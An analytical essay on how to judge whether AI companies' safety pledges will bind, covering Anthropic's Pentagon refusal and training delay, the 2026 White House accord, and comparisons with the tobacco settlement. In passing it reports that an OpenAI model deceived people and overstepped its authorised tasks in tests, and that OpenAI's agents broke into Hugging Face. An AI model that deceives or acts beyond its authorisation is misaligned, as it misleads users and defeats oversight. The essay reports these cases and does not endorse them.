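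The dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence, because Anthropic knew what it was risking. Early in 2026 the US defense department demanded that the company remove limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages defense contractors from using its products. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation, after a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

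The contract was small, at about 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. The designation put far more at risk, and officials had warned of it before the company refused. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, but said it contained similar limits.

Anthropic also gained from refusing. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and many AI researchers dislike military work. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have risked being cut off from the defense industry for a better reputation with customers and recruits, whose responses were harder to predict than the government's.

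The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will defend those two limits even when it stands to lose a lot, but that evidence is fairly narrow. Anthropic had already dropped an earlier ban on military work, as had OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute. When reporters asked Amodei about a strike in Iran that killed about 120 children at a school, he replied that he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that the company's limits allowed such use as long as a human made the final decision. The refusal is much weaker evidence about promises to stop building more powerful models, and Anthropic dropped one such promise the same month.

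In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

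Postponing a major model in a close race is expensive, and OpenAI had probably spent a great deal on this one. But customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company interested only in sales might have held it back too. OpenAI also had reason to avoid another scandal after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and it limited its loss by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision shows that OpenAI can shelve a product because of its tests when safety and commercial interest both favor doing so. Shelving a model that customers were eager to buy and that was dangerous mainly to other people would be more informative.

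Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November 2026, comes closer to a costly signal. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz reports that it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

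The delay does not fit easily with the reasons Anthropic gave in February for dropping the pause. It argued then that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe, yet nine months later it slowed down without its competitors. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and six weeks is much shorter than an indefinite stop. But if Anthropic could delay for six weeks, it could have promised in advance to do so whenever a stated safeguard was not ready. Instead, it announced the delay as a decision already made, so it gets the credit without being bound to repeat it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it has promised a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. That policy could make such delays a rule.

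Other motives could explain the announcement. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, Congress was preparing to consider AI legislation, and Amodei proposed a law in the same essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that outsiders can't see. A chip shortage, for example, could delay training without anyone choosing caution.

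Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was ready to start the training before the delay ended, because it had not published a start date. The company has begun working with resident evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and could compare its internal schedule with what it did. If they reported that the chips and data had been ready six weeks earlier, the delay would be one of the most convincing costly signals any AI company has sent.

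## Markers of a pledge likely to bind, tried on real pledges

Judging Anthropic's six-week delay takes detailed knowledge of the company's schedule, which most people assessing a pledge won't have. They can instead look for simpler features that tend to accompany pledges companies keep even when doing so becomes expensive. The eight markers below come from signalling theory and from the record of tobacco, climate, chemical and AI pledges. The evidence for a marker counts as strong if large comparisons or counts agree with the case histories, moderate if such comparisons are few or disagree, and weak if it consists mostly of theory and single cases.

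### Eight markers

1. The company promises a measurable act, with a date or a trigger. Otherwise nobody can show a breach, and American courts tend to dismiss vague promises as puffery. The evidence is moderate. Companies kept about nine in ten of the cage-free egg pledges that had come due, but nearly a third of companies with measurable emissions targets for 2020 let them disappear.
2. Somebody outside the company checks the result and publishes failures as well as successes. Left to report on themselves, companies probably hid two missed 2020 targets for every one they admitted to CDP. But outside audits of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no detectable effect, perhaps because the auditors certified management systems and not pollution. The evidence is moderate.
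3. Breaking the pledge costs more than the company would gain by it, and nobody has to choose to impose the penalty. A deposit with a third party works this way, and so does a loan whose interest rate rises after a missed target. The evidence for penalties in general is moderate, since missing a 2020 target cost companies almost nothing that researchers could detect, and the trade programmes that kept out dirty companies had a history of expelling members. For automatic penalties it is weak, because so few pledges carry one.
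4. The company pays a cost now that an insincere company would refuse to pay. In the Magdeburg climate game, early payments were a better guide to the final result than pledges were. But the cigarette makers' research money bought them time, and Exxon's spending on algae bought it advertising. With cases on both sides, the evidence is weak.
5. The escape clauses are narrow, and someone other than management has to approve amendments. There is strong evidence that managers who can lower a target often do. In the Harvard database, most US-listed companies with an emissions target revised one before its deadline, and far more of the revisions lowered a target than raised one. Evidence that an outside veto prevents this is much thinner, because companies seldom grant one.
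6. The company has a plan for what it will do if its rivals do not follow. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote clauses that loosened their duties in that situation, which is when a pledge costs most. A company could instead promise a smaller step that it will take alone and a larger one that waits for the others. The evidence is weak, since nobody has compared pledges with and without such a plan.
7. The company's spending and lobbying agree with the pledge. For spending the evidence is strong. Loan records exposed the European banks' net-zero promises as empty in their first two years, and the utilities that joined Climate Challenge early, and later cut their emissions most, had already invested more in pollution controls. For lobbying it is weaker and comes mostly from tobacco and oil company files.
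8. Employees can report a breach without losing their jobs or their money. The public learned that OpenAI's safety team had gone short of computing power because Jan Leike resigned and other insiders spoke to Fortune. The same month, OpenAI abandoned exit agreements that had threatened the vested shares of leavers who criticised it. The evidence is weak, because it consists of cases like this one and nobody can count the breaches that insiders kept quiet about.

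Measurement, checking and penalties have little effect without one another. A $100 million fine with a 2% chance of detection, for example, deters no more than a $2 million fine that is certain. Letting employees speak freely helps by raising the chance of detection. Early payments and consistent spending instead show what the company wanted before any penalty applied.

### The White House accord

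On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the signing, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed the text, but neither company signed.

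The accord fills one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
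- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee all this, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's only reference to law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

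Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the experiments on promises, people often felt bound by their own word, though only a few dollars were at stake and each experiment lasted one session. Zuckerberg or Amodei may feel bound in the same way, but a successor would feel less so. None of the six put up anything that the company would forfeit by breaking the pledge.

The text also sets no dates or penalties, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The external auditor reports to the company's own board, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. They also don't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. In Seoul in 2024, companies including OpenAI and Google promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below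 a stated limit, so the accord is weaker on this point than their earlier pledge.

The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, and they let each company define its own limit. The accord is firmer on outside checks, since the Seoul companies promised only to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing risks. But the Seoul companies also promised to be open with the public about how they were carrying out their commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed at Seoul but not in Washington, so the accord does not cover two of its signatories' largest rivals.

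Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, points out that even in the layer that looks strongest, the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

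Two weeks before the signing, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a more ambitious plan for an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. That authority can fine and expel its members, whereas the accord's signatories agreed only to hold meetings.

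The government that signed the accord is also unlikely to enforce it. On the same day, Trump promised not to limit the development of AI. Duball notes that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with AI misuse, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking its privacy promises. It could still treat a false public statement as deception, so a company would take a much greater legal risk if it announced an audit that never happened than if it openly stopped hiring auditors.

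### What its defenders argue

Most of the accord's defenders present it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". Amodei, who has called for slower development, also called it a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

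Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, but one that leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees a balance between regulation and room for innovation, including in safety.

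Their best argument is that a stricter text was not available. Trump opposes new federal rules, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that consensus in Congress was "elusive". A short, undemanding accord could at least get rivals to agree to the same terms. Lawmakers could later write those terms into law, since the companies would find it awkward to oppose duties they had already accepted.

Several things count against this. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what the accord describes, or had promised to. Binding rules were also available from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on safety frameworks and incident reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed. In the survey experiments on industry codes, a modest programme made officials less inclined to regulate when nearly every company had joined,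 so an easy accord could delay the law it is supposed to lead to.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability and regulation instead. One advantage of liability over the accord is that victims can sue without waiting for a president or a board committee to act. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Duball reports.

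### What has happened since

Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

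On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published the accord's first deadlines, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last item is softer because, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance.

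These dates are an improvement, because anyone can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. They also support the claim that the accord was only a start. But a company can do everything on the list without changing a model or delaying a release. The commitments remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline to finish. Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor, which favours firms the company already knows.

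By these markers, the companies will probably meet the December deadlines, or come close, because hiring an auditor costs them almost nothing and missing the date would be embarrassing. There is much less reason to expect a bad audit to stop a company from releasing a model that customers were waiting for.

### Three pledges against the markers

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause and the 1998 tobacco settlement are useful to compare because the promise has already failed, while the settlement has run for 28 years.

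| Marker | White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Tobacco settlement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable act with a date or trigger | Partly. Dates came two months later, with no standard for a good control | Yes, although Anthropic's own tests decided when the trigger applied | Yes. Yearly payments, and billboards down within 150 days |
| Outside verification that publishes failures | Partly. An outside auditor reports to the company's board | No. Anthropic sent its results to its own board | Yes for payments, which an independent auditor calculates |
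| Penalty larger than the gain, without anyone's choice | No penalty | No penalty beyond lost reputation | Partly. Courts can enforce it, but a state has to sue |
| Cost paid now | Very little | Little at first, more once stronger safeguards were due | Yes, in billions, though smokers covered much of it |
| Narrow escape clauses, outside amendment | No. A company can stop complying when it likes | Narrow clause, but the company could rewrite it | Yes. The states affected must agree |
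| Plan for rivals that do not follow | No, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out | No. A 2024 revision allowed weaker safeguards instead | Yes, in detail |
| Spending and lobbying that agree | Too early to tell | Partly. It paid for safeguards and later endorsed California's law | No. Spending on marketing more than doubled in five years |
| Insiders free to report | Nothing in the four layers | Partly. A later version let staff report breaches anonymously, within the company | Partly. It opened company files but did not protect employees |

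The settlement does best by a wide margin, and the companies have largely kept it, although they have argued over the sums. In 2002, though, a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for aiming magazine advertisements at teenagers, and an appeals court upheld the finding that it had broken the agreement. The state could take Reynolds to court over a specific clause, which nobody could do when Anthropic dropped its pause.

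The settlement's provision for rivals is the most instructive part, because AI companies have found rivals the hardest problem to solve. The signatories feared losing customers to small manufacturers that had not signed and could sell cigarettes for less. If the settlement caused the signatories' combined market share to fall more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, their payments to the states would shrink by 3% for every further point, so a seven-point loss would mean a 15% cut. A state could protect its share of the money by passing and enforcing a law requiring non-signatories to pay into escrow for each pack they sold.

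The arrangement gave the states a financial reason to impose the cost on everyone, so the signatories risked less by keeping their word. Anthropic's October 2024 clause instead let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. An AI company can't write a state law, but it could promise to keep certain safeguards whatever its rivals did and to support a named bill that would require them of every company.

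The comparison is not quite fair to the other two pledges. After their own files had become evidence against them, the cigarette companies signed a contract to end lawsuits that might have cost them much more. Few companies will offer the public terms like these voluntarily. The settlement shows what a pledge looks like when its recipients have bargaining power.

These three cases can't confirm the markers, because the markers are partly based on two of them. The accord is a better test, since its outcome is still open. Other evidence shows that companies keep many pledges that have few of the markers. The egg pledges carried no written penalty and companies could amend them freely, yet companies kept most of them. Most companies with emissions targets for 2020 also reported meeting them, although missing one had almost no consequences. A company may well keep a pledge with few markers if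 doing so is cheap. The markers are meant for cases where keeping the pledge becomes expensive.

### What a reader can check on the first day

Readers can check most of the markers that concern wording on the day of the announcement, by looking for a measure, a date, a verifier, a penalty, escape clauses, an amendment rule and a plan for rivals. On 29 September 2026, a reader could see within minutes that the White House accord lacked dates and penalties. Readers can also see a cost the company has already paid, if it publishes the amount.

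A pledge may later gain details it lacked on the first day, as the December deadlines show, so it is worth rereading after a few months. Companies also remove details, so it helps to save a copy of the original.

Spending and lobbying take longer to check. A reader can look up what the company did before the pledge, but needs at least one new budget to see whether anything changed. In the United States, companies that lobby the federal government report every three months how much they spent and which bills they discussed. They don't have to state which side they took, so the reports show which bills interested a company more reliably than which ones it supported.

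Outsiders can tell whether a verifier will publish failures only once there is a failure to publish. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the AI-research threshold was therefore more informative than a year of favourable reports would have been. Similarly, a company can publish a good policy for protecting insiders on the first day, but outsiders learn whether it works when an employee uses it and keeps their job.

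### How companies could imitate the markers

If investors and campaigners start to reward these markers, companies will look for the easiest way to display them. Freelancers did the same with the free availability marker, and once nearly nine in ten had set it, it meant almost nothing.

Outside verification is probably the easiest marker to imitate. Desai describes how an evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator might also have helped design the controls it was judging. A reader can ask who chose the evaluator, who set the scope, who sees the full report, and whether the evaluator has ever published a finding that hurt a paying client.

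Bodies that write the rules for verification can also be compromised. The open letter *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* calls on them to disclose who funds them and to keep industry out of choosing the members meant to represent everyone else. A company could follow the same principle by letting a regulator or a university pick its auditor from a list. That would be a very small burden for an honest company but a problem for one relying on a friendly report.

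Automatic penalties are much harder to fake. A company that deposits $500 million with a third party, on terms it can't change, has a reason to keep its pledge even if it made the deposit for publicity. It could still avoid the penalty by defining a breach so narrowly that one never occurs.

Counting a pledge's markers can also mislead a reader. Suppose that companies keep half of all pledges, and that each marker is twice as common among kept pledges as among broken ones. Four markers that appear independently multiply the odds by 16, raising the chance that the company will keep its pledge from 50% to 94%. If the four always appear together, for instance because they all follow from signing a contract, they provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is only 67%. Real markers are probably somewhere between these extremes, so a pledge with six is not necessarily much more likely to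 be kept than one with three.

### Modest promises, changed facts and harm that happens anyway

Strict tests favour companies that promise little. Suppose one manufacturer makes a binding promise to cut its emissions by 10%, with a 95% chance of success and no cut if it fails. Another makes a loosely binding promise to cut them by 40%, with a 50% chance of success and a 15% cut if it fails. The markers would rank the first promise higher, but someone who cares about clean air should prefer the second, because its expected cut is 27.5% rather than 9.5%.

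This worry has empirical support, because companies with harder emissions targets tended to complete a larger share of them. The remedy is to judge how much a pledge would achieve separately from how firmly it binds, and never to let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Campaigners could also ask an ambitious company for a firm minimum beneath its looser goal, such as a guaranteed 15% with 40% as the aim.

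A pledge can also bind a company to the wrong thing. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge stopped being informative once its models passed most of them. A company with a contract that required only those tests would have spent money to learn very little. This is Holden Karnofsky's argument for flexible policies, and it is a good argument against fixing technical details for ten years, but a weaker one against letting an outsider approve the changes. The outsider may be slow or know less than the company, but a company with a sound reason for a change should usually be able to explain it to a competent reviewer.

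Changing facts caused a different problem for the tobacco settlement. Its marketing rules covered cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, because those were the products people knew in 1998. When the e-cigarette maker Juul attracted large numbers of teenagers two decades later, the states had to file new lawsuits, and in 2022 Juul agreed to pay more than 30 of them about $440 million.

Even a pledge that a company keeps fully may not prevent the harm. The cigarette companies took down their billboards and then spent far more on other marketing, chiefly discounts on cigarettes. Their yearly marketing spending in the United States rose from under $7 billion in 1998 to about $15 billion in 2003. Smoking among American high school students still fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, and the price rises that paid for the settlement probably caused part of that drop. So the companies' payments may have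 protected teenagers more than their promises about advertising did.

A pledge can also fail to prevent harm because companies that never made it cause the harm. A Dutch appeals court refused to order Shell to cut its customers' emissions partly because it thought other companies might sell the fuel instead. Similarly, all six signatories of the White House accord could hire excellent auditors and fix every problem the auditors found, and a developer that had not signed could still build a dangerous model.
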